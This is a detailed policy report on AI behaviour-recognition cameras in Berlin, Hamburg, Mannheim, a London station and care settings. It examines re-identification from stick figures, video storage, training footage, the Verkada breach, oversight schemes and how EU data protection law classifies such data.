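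Identifying someone gets harder as the gallery grows because more people in it look alike to the software. If the software can't tell four people apart, it has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. The number of lookalikes grows faster with some methods than with others. Among 100 people, software that recognises authors by their writing does about as well as one face recognition system. In much larger groups, the writing software fails for almost everyone, while the formula predicts that the face recognition system would pick the right person 62 per cent of the time among 7.5 billion.

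A single rate for 40 people doesn't show which pattern stick figures follow. Researchers could learn more with little extra work by repeating the test with 10 and 20 of the same people and fitting the formula to the results, but the forecast for larger groups would be rough. For methods based on machine learning, the formula's typical error was 10 percentage points for a gallery ten times the size and 18 points for one 100 times the size. A station with 20,000 passengers has 500 times as many people as the laboratory test, and Rocher and colleagues did not try their formula on gait or stick figures.

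But the group of possible matches can be smaller than the whole station. Someone who knows that a woman fell on a particular platform at 8.14 may have to tell her apart from only four other people. A care home with 20 residents is also smaller than the laboratory group of 40, so a rate measured on that group could understate the risk in both cases.

### People who are easier to recognise than average

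An identification rate of 5 per cent could mean that an attacker recognises each person in one clip out of 20, or that the attacker recognises one person in 20 every time and nobody else. In a care home with 20 residents, the second case leaves one resident with no protection.

Rocher and colleagues warn that a low average risk of identification does not make data anonymous, because some people may still stand out, even in a very large crowd. When unusual characteristics are common enough, the number of people with a unique combination keeps growing as the crowd grows, even though their share of it shrinks.

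The theoretical limit is also an average, so it can be low even when some clips fully identify a resident. Suppose 20 residents appear equally often and only one shuffles. A perfect shuffle warning identifies that resident whenever it sounds, but it sounds for only 1 clip in 20. It therefore reveals an average of 0.29 bits about identity per clip, compared with the 4.3 bits needed to identify one of 20 people.

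Care homes need the rate for the most exposed person, which Carr and colleagues published alongside the average. A resident with an unusual walk may be both more likely to fall and easier to recognise, so the privacy filter may least protect the people who benefit most from a fall alarm.

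## What happens to the raw video

An operator that keeps the raw video can see who is in it without having to work that out from stick figures or blurred clips. How well any of these techniques protects people therefore depends on where the conversion happens and what the operator keeps afterwards.

### Four places to apply the protection

Suppose again that a woman trips over a bag on a station platform at 8.14. The table shows who could see a recognisable picture of her under four arrangements.

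| Arrangement | What the operator keeps | Who can see her, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The camera converts the picture itself | Stick figures or alarms | Nobody, unless someone changes the camera's software |
| A server converts a copy of the video | Stick figures and raw video | Control-room staff live, and anyone with access to the recordings until the operator deletes them |
| Screens stay blurred until an alarm | Usually the raw video | Control-room staff after an alarm, and anyone with access to the recordings |
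| The system blurs the video and encrypts the original | Both versions | Anyone with the key, for as long as the encrypted original exists |

A camera with its own processor can compute people's joint positions in a frame and then overwrite the frame, so the raw picture exists for only a moment. Anyone who stole the operator's files would get stick figures, which may help identify the people filmed but don't show their faces. However, staff can't check an alarm properly, because they would see a stick figure lying down but not whether the person was bleeding. If someone had pushed the person, the police would have no picture of the attacker. Processors in cameras are also usually weaker than those in a data centre, so the detector may have to be simpler.

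Converting the video on a server limits only what the behaviour classifier receives. Staff can still watch the raw video live, and anyone with the raw and converted recordings can match them by timestamp.

Blurring the screens until there is an alarm protects people from being watched. Suppose four cameras run for ten hours a day and an officer looks at a clear picture for one minute after each alert. At Hansaplatz's rate of 15 alerts a day, the officer would see 15 minutes of clear video out of 40 hours, or 0.6 per cent. But the officer would no longer notice what the software misses, such as the drunk people and medical emergencies that Mannheim's officers found on ordinary screens.

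With reversible protection, the decision about who may see the raw video can be made later. The operator can split the key so that nobody can use it alone. In a simplified version, the key is a number from 0 to 9,999, say 7,301. A court holds a random number, 4,118, and the police hold the difference, 3,183. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key (if the counting starts again at 0 after 9,999), but adding them restores it. Splitting the key suits an investigation the next day but not a fall alarm, which staff have to check within seconds. If the control room holds the whole key so that staff can respond in time, the system works much like screens that clear after an alarm.

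### The argument that data protection needs AI

Müller told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that his team could not provide its level of data protection without AI. He said conventional cameras record everything, both people going about their day and mass brawls, so something has to separate the relevant footage from the irrelevant. Dregger called this enormous progress for data protection, provided the technology works.

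The quarter of an hour in the example above shows why the argument is plausible. Software can sort video that a person would otherwise have to watch. But the benefit comes from what the operator then hides or deletes, and an operator can install the software without hiding or deleting anything.

Marx made this objection at the same hearing. He said that the Hamburg police have the old cameras, the AI, and now video that they keep for several months for training. He concluded that the system is much more intrusive than anything before it. Knopp added that Hamburg had expanded its video observation along with the AI. The software is also spreading in the city's underground. Kurz (2026) reports in *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* that Landungsbrücken station is due to get it early in 2027.

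Though Marx's objection describes Hamburg well, it doesn't refute Müller's argument for a system that blurs its screens and quickly deletes everything except alarms. But few police forces would want such a system. Martin Matz, a Social Democrat who supports Berlin's project, told the committee that the cameras should also help to solve crimes afterwards. If a man reports the next day that someone hit him on the square, and the software missed it, the police can help him only if they kept the video of everyone who was there.

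### Storage in Berlin and Mannheim

Berlin's system at Kottbusser Tor began running in late October 2026 with 30 cameras (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*). Oliver Türpe, the Berlin police's chief digital officer, had said in June that the police would keep the video for a month in their own data centre, and that each camera would send its pictures over a dedicated network separate from the internet.

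A closed network makes it much harder for strangers to reach the video, but it offers less protection against misuse by people who work with the system. The city's interior department, the Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport, estimated in its *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026) that full operation would need nine more IT staff, although a service contract might reduce that number. Some of these staff will presumably need administrator access to the servers that hold the recordings.

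It also doesn't restrict what the police themselves do with the video. Franco asked at the hearing whether they would use it for data analysis or to train other AI programs, and said the new police law allows both. Türpe replied only about training the alarm software, and Müller could think of no other sensible purpose. When Franco asked again, nobody answered. The law does forbid using the video to train programs for remote biometric identification.

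Mannheim's system is even more isolated. Müller said it has no connection to the internet or to the police's internal network, and that the control room gets a warning if someone cuts a camera's cable. The separation from the police network was mainly meant to stop experimental software from disrupting that network, but it also keeps the video away from other police computers.

Mannheim also pixelates every façade so coarsely that, in Müller's words, viewers can't tell a window from a wall. Operators can switch the pixels to solid black. The system treats lawns the same way, because people may want to sunbathe there. Müller considers the window problem solved for good, and he may well be right. Buildings don't move, so a fixed mask can cover them without detection software, whereas a filter for people fails whenever the software misses someone.

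He also said that the system doesn't show whether a shop sells fruit or offers drug counselling. The picture does hide this, but an officer who works in Mannheim may know what is at that address, and the person walking up to the door is still on camera. Berlin's police president promised similar protection for entrances and windows at Kottbusser Tor without saying how it would work. Franco recalled that the cameras at the police station there broke data protection rules when the police installed them.

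### Why better detection needs video of real people

Hamburg's police want to reduce false alarms by training the software on footage of their own squares. *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), the annual report of Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), describes the process. Police staff pick out scenes by hand, such as unusual weather, difficult light and false detections, then save the clips and send them to the Fraunhofer institute that develops the software. The first delivery took place on 8 January 2026.

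False detections are especially useful for training the software because they are examples of its mistakes. They are also recordings of people who did nothing that should have raised an alarm, such as a couple hugging or a child kicking a football. Without the software, the police would have had no reason to select and keep those few seconds of video.

Türpe said that Berlin would probably train only on alarm clips, after officers marked each one as relevant or not. This would exclude the great majority of the video. But if Berlin's alarms resembled those on Hansaplatz, more than 99 per cent of the clips would show people of no interest to the police.

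Training on alarms also can't teach the software about the incidents it misses, since those raise no alarm. Someone has to look for them in the ordinary recordings. Staff did this for fare dodging at Willesden Green station, according to TfL's *Smart Stations*, the transport authority's own review of the trial. They watched several hours of video, noted what the software had missed and used those cases for training. The number of alerts then rose hugely. To catch more falls or fights this way, an operator would have to let staff watch more people who neither fell nor fought.

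### What Hamburg's commissioner concluded

The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, is generally critical of police video surveillance, which he regards as a considerable intrusion on people who have given no cause for it, but he had no fundamental objection to the training. His office saw no potential for discrimination in the way staff label the clips. Only a few named, security-checked employees at the institute can access the clips, and they work in a secured network. The police can't access the institute's copies. They promised to put up QR codes on the squares that link to information about the project.

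The institute may keep the clips until the project ends, which the commissioner expected to be in August 2026. He accepted that it needs them that long because it adapts the software step by step. This seven-month period is far longer than the one month Berlin plans to keep ordinary video, but it applies only to selected scenes.

His office also asked whether someone could recover the training clips from the finished model. The institute replied that this is practically impossible because the model contains only abstract parameters and Hamburg's clips make up a very small part of the training data. That is probably right for a model that classifies movement, but the HmbBfDI describes no test of it, and the clips' small share of the data doesn't by itself protect each person in them. Differential privacy could limit that risk but would make the model somewhat less accurate.

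The review started slowly because the police handed over the necessary documents only after repeated requests. The commissioner did not have complete information until August 2025, although the police answered his later questions promptly.

### Acted, generated and stick-figure training data

Developers have tried to avoid using recordings of the public by staging incidents. In Mannheim, police officers act out scripted fights, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Überwachung mit KI*. At Willesden Green, staff spent many days acting out incidents, including a fall on the stairs, and a police firearms officer posed with a machete and a handgun. TfL had also wanted to detect aggression but gave up, partly because of the training data it would have needed. It detected raised arms instead, a gesture that frightened staff could also use to call for help.

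Berlin's software learns partly from AI-generated videos. *Für die Überwachungs-KI gibt es nie genug Gewalt* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that this makes good quality hard to achieve, and that the project also uses data from the people it watches to improve the software. One generated scene in the article shows two men fighting in a train carriage.

Generated video is most useful for rare violence, because a developer can create footage of a stabbing from a prompt without anyone being hurt. It is less useful for reducing false alarms, because the developer must first know which harmless actions cause them. Hugs are one example, and few people would have thought of another, sitting with dangling legs. Real video reveals such cases. Once an operator has found one, actors or a video generator could reproduce it, and the operator could then delete the original clip. Hamburg could test how much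 real footage adds by comparing its old and new models on the same recordings.

Keeping only stick figures would work for one part of the system, the classifier, because it never receives the picture and developers can train it on joint positions. An officer would first watch the clip and label it a hug or an attack. The operator would then store the stick figures with that label and delete the video. The stored figures might still identify someone, but they would reveal much less than the clip.

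The person detector and the pose estimation network need pictures. Many of the scenes Hamburg collects, such as those with rain or difficult light, probably cause errors at these earlier stages. A stick figure would preserve such an error but not show its cause. Developers who later improved the pose network would also need the original video to recalculate the old stick figures. Stick figures can therefore replace only some of the identifiable training data.

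### Unblurred faces at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) unblurred people's faces at Willesden Green, as the press reported. TfL says the trial began with the rule that the system would store images of incidents for 14 days with all faces blurred and would not use facial recognition.

After about six months, the steering group extended the trial, mainly to catch people who repeatedly dodged fares. The new requirements included unblurred faces, a reference number for each case, and a way to link cases involving the same person. Staff also had to be able to search and export cases, and to keep those of repeat offenders for longer than 14 days. The plan was to work out when these people travelled so that inspectors could be waiting for them.

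Within a year, the station had gone from anonymising people to re-identifying them with the same cameras. This was an official decision, and data protection staff updated their assessment of the risks. The change covered only fare dodging, which is an offence, and the review gives no sign that staff unblurred people who had fallen or used facial recognition. It led to no cases against repeat offenders because station staff submitted too few reports and time ran out.

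But the change was possible only because the cameras still sent recognisable pictures. If they had sent only stick figures, the team would have had to alter or replace the cameras, which is slower and harder to do unnoticed than changing a setting.

### The Verkada breach

The American company Verkada sells security cameras that store video in the cloud. In March 2021 an intruder used a weakness in its customer support server to take over an account with full administrator rights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) alleges that the intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, children playing, and prisoners in their cells. Verkada learned of this only after the intruder told a news organisation, which asked the company for comment.

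The intruder could have opened 150,000 live cameras, the figure often given in accounts of the breach. The U.S. Department of Justice, citing Verkada's internal investigation, puts the number actually accessed in the thousands. Verkada has said there is no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras of 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. These last two figures could both be right, since a hospital or prison may have dozens of cameras.

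The intruder also used Verkada's "People Analytics", a tool that lets customers filter pictures of people in their buildings by gender or clothing colour and search for faces. An outside consultant had warned the company about serious security gaps weeks before the intrusion. Verkada was later fined for breaking the rules on marketing e-mails, not for exposing the patients, the news site The Record reported.

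Berlin's and Mannheim's closed networks would block this route, because their cameras can't be reached from the internet. Converting the picture inside the camera would have only partly protected the patients filmed by Verkada's cameras. The intruder could also send commands to customers' cameras, and someone with that much control might be able to switch the conversion off.

### How outsiders could check a promise

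A passenger on a platform can't tell which of the four arrangements is in use, because the cameras look the same. Even an inspector who finds no raw video on a server can't rule out a copy elsewhere. Only a low-resolution sensor can be verified by examining it, because anyone can see that it can't record a face.

Regulators can inspect systems and demand documents, as Hamburg's commissioner did. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, criticises her city's project but is sceptical about making such checks by her office compulsory, she says in an interview by Kurz (2026), *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“*.

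Technology can verify part of what an operator promises. *Vronicle* (2021) describes a system that runs video-processing programs in a sealed area of a computer's processor. The processor issues a signed fingerprint of each program, and the viewer's app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. An auditor could use the same method to confirm that a station's stored clips had passed through a particular blurring program. Somebody would still have to decide which programs to approve, a question the prototype leaves open. The signature also doesn't show what happened to other copies of the video.

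Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan proposes monitoring what leaves the system. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes his plan, which is for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. A city's AI would sit behind a firewall run by an independent body, the Recorder. Before any result left the system, the operator would have to declare which cameras and period it came from and what it would be used for. The Recorder would check the declaration against the legal rules and enter its decision in a record that is hard to alter.

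The Recorder can't see the video, which avoids creating yet another body that watches people. But it also can't tell whether a declaration is true. In Fujii's example, an operator claims to be looking for a missing child and then uses the footage for something else. Only an unannounced audit would expose this, by comparing the declaration with what the operator actually released. Fujii sets no fixed number of audits. He wants misuse not to pay, which means roughly that

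chance of being caught × penalty > benefit of misuse.

If auditors checked one release in 50 and always recognised a false declaration, the penalty would have to exceed 50 times the operator's gain to deter one. That is hard to achieve with fines against a police force, since the city would be paying itself. Criminal liability for individual officers, which Fujii's plan also allows, would be a stronger deterrent.

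*No Trust Without Trust Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from the same university, argues that trust in AI has to come from such institutions, not from ethical declarations. The plan depends heavily on them, but Fujii names no existing body that could act as the Recorder, and he acknowledges that the operators might gain influence over it. If a city adopted discriminatory rules, the Recorder would enforce them.

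At Willesden Green, such a system would have recorded the decision to unblur faces, so outsiders with access to the record could have learned of it at the time. It would not have prevented the change, because Transport for London had approved the new purpose and could have declared it truthfully. It would have been little help against the Verkada intruder, because someone who bypasses the firewall makes no declaration and leaves nothing for an auditor to compare. Only ordinary computer security can stop or detect such an intruder.

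## Whether being watched harms people who are never identified

Some critics would object even if the operator deleted the raw video at once, nobody misused the system, and no attacker ever identified a person from a stick figure. They think re-identification is the wrong issue to debate, because software that judges conduct can bring a patrol to someone whose name nobody knows. They add that people who expect this will change their behaviour, and that the burden falls mostly on those the police already watch closely. If they are right, better anonymisation would leave much of the harm in place.

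For *Human Activity Recognition* (2025), Schabacher and Spallinger interviewed people involved in the Mannheim project and visited the city. They compare behaviour recognition to gatekeeping. A doorman checks who someone is and lets them in or turns them away. An open square has no visible gate, and nobody needs to know who anyone is. The software sorts wanted from unwanted conduct, and the police can then step in against the unwanted kind.

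### A patrol for someone without a name

Police officers have never needed people's names to notice a fight, but the software changes which behaviour makes them look. Knopp's team interviewed police officers and people on Hamburg's Hansaplatz in 2025. He told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that the test had created categories of suspicion, such as hugging, kicking a football, pushing a pram or lying down, that played no such role in police video observation before and have no equivalent in criminal law.

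The harm depends on how an officer responds to the alert. If the officer dismisses it, a couple whose hug triggered it will never know that a stranger looked at them for a few seconds. If a patrol comes, they have to explain themselves and may have to show their papers, which ends their anonymity. Berlin's police law forbids the software to trigger official measures automatically, so a person always decides. Knopp had no access to Hamburg's control room and can't say how often officers sent a patrol to people who had done nothing wrong.

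An incident that should raise an alarm doesn't always bring a patrol. The day after the opening ceremony at Kottbusser Tor, Schwarzbeck watched a man in a wheelchair open a bag of medicines. A woman reached for it, and another man shoved her. No patrol came. The people on the square couldn't tell whether the cameras had missed the scene, or whether the software or the officer on duty had judged it harmless.

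### Who sets off the alarms

*Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reports that Berlin's software currently looks for movements that suggest an assault and for people lying down. Lying down is not an offence. The police look for it because they want to find people who need help, but most of the people who lie on the ground at Kottbusser Tor are homeless.

The police recorded 461 assaults there in 2025, or about 1.3 a day. If every lying person set off an alert, a man who lay down on his mattress twice a day would cause more alerts than all the assaults combined. Someone who spends ten hours a day on the square is also on camera 300 times as long as a commuter who crosses it in two minutes, which leaves much more time for him to be mistaken for an attacker.

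Müller's classifier receives no information about skin colour or sex. Because it relies on movement alone, it could direct attention more fairly than an officer at ordinary screens, who may choose whom to follow by skin colour or clothes. But a rule that flags everyone lying down still produces most of its alerts about homeless people. The officer who checks an alert also sees more than a stick figure. Schwarzbeck reports that when Berlin presented its system with a staged fight, the police saw a clear picture of it. Knopp said nobody yet knows how the software responds to people whose disability or mental illness affects how they move.

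Hamburg's underground operator also looks for people lying down. Matthies (2026), in *KI-Pilotprojekt der Hamburger U-Bahn*, argues that such a system turns social exclusion into a technical norm. That conclusion seems hasty for a platform, where someone on the ground may be about to roll onto the track. The argument also leaves out people who are ill. Passers-by often assume a man in a sleeping bag is asleep, but if he has had a stroke, an alert could save his life.

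Much depends on who answers the alert. A drug user at Kottbusser Tor who calls himself "Dude", and who was homeless for four years, told Schwarzbeck that whenever someone calls the police, the homeless person ends up as the culprit. He also said the police usually leave the man in the sleeping bag alone. The city could send a paramedic or a social worker instead of a police patrol, but it would have to pay for one.

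### Whether people change what they do

Hansaplatz is a refuge for homeless people and others with few places to go, so they can't avoid its cameras as easily as other residents can. Some of the people Knopp's team interviewed felt permanently watched and suspected. Social workers said that people were nevertheless staying away, and that they had therefore lost a fixed place to meet those they help. Knopp stressed that the cameras were only one of many measures on the square. His interviews don't show how much of the effect was due to the cameras rather than patrols, or to the software rather than the cameras themselves.

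Berlin has the same difficulty. Its interior department acknowledged in March that people of interest to the police were moving from Kottbusser Tor into side streets to escape surveillance. The new system started only in October, so existing police pressure was enough to move them. A study of crack use commissioned by the city's health department concluded that repressive measures mainly shift the drug scene elsewhere. "Dude" expects the cameras to do no more than that. A resident quoted in *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) fears that dealers will move deeper into the residential streets.

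Supporters of the cameras rely on a similar effect when they expect cameras to deter crime. Berlin's police president told the hearing that crime had fallen wherever other cities had installed video surveillance, though never because of cameras alone. If cameras can change how thieves behave, they can probably change how other people behave too. The effect may be weaker on people who are doing nothing illegal, since they have less to lose by being seen.

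What people believe about a system may matter more than what it does. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What Trust Looks Like When Everyone Is Watching* describes research with both police and protesters. Most requests for AI within the police were for tools to filter and summarise data, but protesters assumed the police had growing powers of AI surveillance. One of the researchers concluded that the idea of such surveillance can by itself shape behaviour. Showing people as stick figures can therefore reassure only those who know about it and believe the operator.

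People at Kottbusser Tor would have learned little about the system. The signs there are slightly larger than an A4 sheet and don't mention that the video may be used to train software. In August the police declined to say which movements the system looks for. An enquiry by the Greens has since produced a list: physical altercations, assaults, and people who are helpless or lying on the ground. A couple who read the list would see that it doesn't include hugging, but they wouldn't learn that the software may mistake a hug for something on the list.

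Many people have not noticed the cameras. Four men drinking beer outside a shop were astonished when Schwarzbeck pointed out the cameras, which can hardly have changed how they behaved. One said he wanted to be asked before anyone filmed him. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* quotes men on a test square in Mannheim who were unbothered by the trial. One remarked that Mannheim was always first to test things.

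Schabacher and Spallinger would see such calm as part of the problem. They argue that long trials get people used to the technology, whose functions the authorities can later extend. That is plausible, but it makes the critics' case hard to disprove, because both unease and calm then count as evidence of harm. Counting who uses a square, and for what, before and after the software starts would provide better evidence.

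Berlin politicians took this worry seriously when police planned to test behaviour recognition at the state parliament. heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reported that the plans treated "loitering without reason" as grounds for an alarm, and that Schrader feared the cameras would deter citizens from talking to their representatives. The interior senator dropped the site after members objected, and even Matz, who supports the project, called the choice of site foolish. Social work organisations raised much the same concern about Kottbusser Tor, where the cameras were installed anyway. They wrote to Schrader that clients might stay away and that their own staff would have to consider whether a gesture could bring the police.

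### Being used for training, and losing the trees

Some people on Hansaplatz object to being used to train the software. A social worker told Knopp's team that on such squares "something is permanently being trained". Since Hamburg allowed training on real footage, anyone who crosses the square may have their picture used to improve the software. Knopp warned that people who feel like test subjects may conclude that their safety no longer comes first, and lose trust in the police.

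Knopp broadens this argument in *Data Sacrifices and Purification*, an abstract for a conference talk. He argues that behaviour recognition still demands what he calls data sacrifices, although police and developers present it as "good" surveillance in contrast to face recognition. These sacrifices include the training data, the systematic errors and the new laws that restrict civil liberties. The complaint is that the police took something from the people in the training clips without asking and that others get most of the benefit, even if the people filmed suffer no measurable damage.

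Cameras also need a clear view. Knopp pointed out that this can conflict with shade trees, benches and sheltered corners. Schrader asked whether the city would exempt crime hot spots from its law on planting thousands of new trees. The interior senator, Iris Spranger, replied only that she did not think trees would now be planted in the cameras' lines of sight. A hotter square with fewer places to sit would affect everyone who uses it, including people who never set off an alarm.

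### The case for accepting the cameras

Someone being kicked in the head has far more at stake than someone an officer glances at by mistake. Müller, who says a patrol can arrive within a minute or two, asked the hearing who would not want an attack on themselves stopped as quickly as possible. His question also applies to the people critics worry about. "Dude" said that people in the drug scene at Kottbusser Tor steal from one another. Those who spend their days and nights there are also the most likely to be hurt there when nobody else is around.

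Local opinion is divided. Spranger said that traders and tenants at Kottbusser Tor had written to her in support. On Hansaplatz, Knopp found that people tended to approve if they did not see themselves as the police's main target, or if they stood to gain in disputes over who uses the square. Their view is still legitimate, because a shopkeeper who has to step over broken glass every morning also has an interest in the square.

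Müller also told the hearing that 84 to 85 per cent of people in Mannheim surveys approve of his system. He did not say who had been asked, how many had answered or what the question was. The figure is believable, because Germans have long supported ordinary video surveillance. Hessisches Landeskriminalamt's *Handlungsempfehlung für die Errichtung und den Betrieb von Videoschutzanlagen im öffentlichen Raum* (2025), guidance from the criminal police of the state of Hesse, cites three national polls:

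| Year | Share | What they agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 88% | Video surveillance increases safety in everyday life |
| 2016 | 82% | There should be more of it in public squares |
| 2017 | 81% | It means more safety rather than an intrusion on personal freedom |

None of these questions mentioned software that judges behaviour, so the similar figure from Mannheim may mostly reflect support for cameras in general. Majority approval also can't settle a complaint that the cameras burden some people more than others. If 850 of 1,000 people approve, the other 150 could include everyone in the sample who sleeps outdoors, and a survey sent to home addresses would not reach people who sleep outdoors.

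### Care homes and hospital wards

In a care home, the alarm is meant to help the person on camera. Even so, a resident who fears lying on the floor all night after a fall may gladly accept a fall detector and still refuse a camera in the bedroom. On a public square, a man lying on a mattress has to put up with being watched so that the police can find somebody else's attacker.

A resident who refuses a camera in their room objects to being seen undressed, using a commode or crying. Hiding their identity does little to help, since the staff know whose room it is. This changes how privacy filters usually rank. Blurring the face makes it harder for a stranger to identify the resident, but it is useless here because it leaves the naked body in view. A silhouette hides the skin but shows that someone is undressing, or that there are two people in the bed. A stick figure shows less of the body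 but still records how often the resident gets up at night. An alarm without a picture shows none of this, but a nurse then has to go and look.

Asking residents whether they accept "a camera" is therefore too vague. They need to see the picture that staff would see, and to know whether it appears all the time or only after an alarm. Their answers may also differ between the lounge, the bedroom and the bathroom. The same resident might agree to a floor sensor or a very coarse infrared sensor but refuse a camera set to produce equally coarse pictures, because the camera could show more if someone changed the setting.

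The two homes in British Columbia obtained consent on admission, but such consent may not mean much. A family that has waited months for a place is unlikely to turn it down because of a camera. A relative may decide for a resident with dementia, and may care more about safety than the resident would. Visitors, care workers and a room-mate are on camera too. Consent means more if the resident can refuse without losing the place or the usual care, and can change their mind or switch the device off while washing.

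Patients on psychiatric wards are even less able to refuse, because some are detained. In England the dispute centres on Oxevision, a system with an infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom. It measures pulse and breathing and alerts staff to possible danger. Its supporters argue that patients sleep better if a nurse doesn't have to wake them for every check, and that staff can more quickly reach someone who is harming themselves. The Stop Oxevision campaign objects that wards have used it without meaningful consent, and that a camera can frighten people who already feel watched or who have been abused.

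Both sides could be right about different patients. Some may prefer a camera to a nurse shining a torch in their face at night, while others may lie awake because of the camera. This is a reason to let each patient choose, but that is difficult if a ward has fewer night staff and relies on the system to watch every room. Better anonymisation would not solve these problems, because nurses have to know which patient is in danger.

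### A detector that never errs

A hypothetical detector reports every assault and every fall in which someone needs help, and nothing else. It stores no pictures and can't reveal who anyone is, and everybody knows this.

If the system raises no wrong alerts, many of the objections disappear. No patrol visits a couple for hugging or a child for kicking a ball, and the man asleep on his mattress sets off no alarm. Officers can't place too much trust in a wrong alert. People have no reason to avoid harmless gestures, and the developer needs no more footage from the square.

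That last gain, though, comes from how the task is defined, not from accuracy. A detector that is never wrong about whether someone is *lying down* would report the sleeping man every night, while a less accurate one might sometimes miss him. Better training can't solve this. The operator has to decide whether the detector should look for a posture or for a person in need, and need is much harder to see.

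Displacement would also remain a problem with a perfect detector, because attackers who know that it covers one square can go to the next street, where their victims have no such protection. Nor would a perfect detector settle who decides which behaviours it reports. An operator could add begging, drinking or sitting on the steps to the assaults it already detects, and the police could then clear people away without identifying them. Verfassungsblog's *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) already criticises Berlin's rules as vague.

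Perfect detection might itself be objectionable. Boers, Grimme and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social control through data science systems* that societies benefit from enforcing their norms selectively, because punishing some offences is enough to confirm a norm, while pursuing all of them would stigmatise many people and reduce individual autonomy. This is a weak reason to let a serious beating go unnoticed, and few victims would accept it. It is a stronger reason to overlook minor acts, such as when one friend shoves another in a quarrel outside a bar and they make up before anyone could arrive. Researchers are already working on software to detect pushing, and a detector that caught every shove would bring the police into thousands of quarrels that now end on their own.

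Even a perfect detector might be unwelcome in a bedroom. A resident can believe that no picture leaves the device and still not want to undress in front of a camera.

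## How the law separates behaviour from biometrics

An operator has to know what kind of data a fall or fight detector will handle before switching it on. EU data protection law covers personal data, adds stricter rules for biometric data used to recognise people, and does not apply to anonymous data. The category depends more on what someone could do with a recording, and what the operator intends to do with it, than on what it looks like.

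The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to care homes, hospitals and transport companies. For police work, each EU country has its own rules based on the Law Enforcement Directive, which defines these kinds of data in the same way.

### Personal, anonymous and biometric data

Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person. "Identified" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. If many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, a camera operator can identify that person without a name. The woman who trips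 over a bag on the platform is identified in the same sense as soon as a guard can pick her out and send help.

Data is anonymous only if the risk of someone identifying a person in it, using means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant, though it need not be zero. The EDPB says those who might try can include dishonest employees, the police and criminals, and it warns against assuming that nobody would want to. It also treats a whole data set as personal if one person in it remains identifiable, unless the operator handles that person's data separately. A low average identification rate is therefore not enough if one or two people are much easier to recognise than the rest.

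Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's body or behaviour and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. An ordinary photograph of a face doesn't qualify until software measures the face to recognise the person. The GDPR's strictest rules apply only when an operator processes biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone. A file of stick figures showing how people walk could therefore be biometric data, because it makes identification possible, yet fall outside those rules if the operator doesn't process it for that purpose.

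### One fall in four formats

Suppose the station stores the woman's fall in one of the four forms below.

| What the station stores | Is it personal data? | Do the strict biometric rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Yes | Only if software uses it to recognise people |
| Blurred figure | Yes, for anyone who has the original or can still recognise her | Only if software uses her build or gait to recognise her |
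| Stick figure | Yes, if the station also keeps the video; otherwise it depends on what the holder can match it with | Only if software uses it to recognise her |
| Feature vector | As for a stick figure | Yes, if the operator uses it to recognise her by body or gait; normally not if it only detects falls |

The EDPB proposes three tests for the harder cases: whether the data contain a unique combination of values for one person, whether someone can link them to other records of that person, and whether someone can infer something specific and meaningful about that person. A stick figure of a fall would probably fail the first test, because no two people produce exactly the same thousands of numbers. If it has a timestamp, it fails the second for anyone who has the video. It may fail the third if it shows a limp and the holder knows whose limp it is. Failing a test means only that the operator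 has to look further, since unique numbers identify nobody if the holder has nothing to compare them with.

A feature vector is harder to judge because nobody can tell what it reveals about a person by looking at the numbers. Fioresi and colleagues re-identified people using features from a network not trained to recognise them. A station that stored such features for a fall detector would probably hold personal data, but the strict biometric rules would not apply because the station would not be using the features to identify anyone.

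Müller's claim that his stick figures are completely anonymous is therefore wrong in law for as long as the police also hold the video, which is a month in Berlin. The statutory ban on remote biometric identification doesn't change this, because an officer with a timestamp can find the right moment in the recording without biometrics. A legal ban can make a method of identification so unlikely that it no longer counts, and Berlin's ban might do that for gait recognition only. The EDPB tells operators covered by the GDPR not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

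Data protection law still applies to converting the picture inside the camera, because the camera briefly processes personal data. The operator therefore needs a legal basis for the conversion. A private operator that relies on its legitimate interests must weigh them against those of the people filmed, and converting and deleting the picture immediately counts in its favour.

### When the same data are personal only for some holders

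If a station sends its stick figures to a university that has no access to the video, a case about a Spanish bank largely determines whether the university holds personal data.

After Banco Popular failed in 2017, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation, and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, sets out two conclusions that matter for cameras. Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned.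 But the duty to inform people depends on the data collector's position at the time of collection.

So the stick figures may be anonymous for the university but still personal data for the station, which has to tell passengers that it shares them. The EDPB adds two conditions. If the university works on the station's instructions, as a software supplier usually does, the data are personal for both, because what matters is the station's position. If the university is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the passengers, they become personal for the university too. A contractual promise not to do so helps, but it carries less weight than an enforced legal ban.

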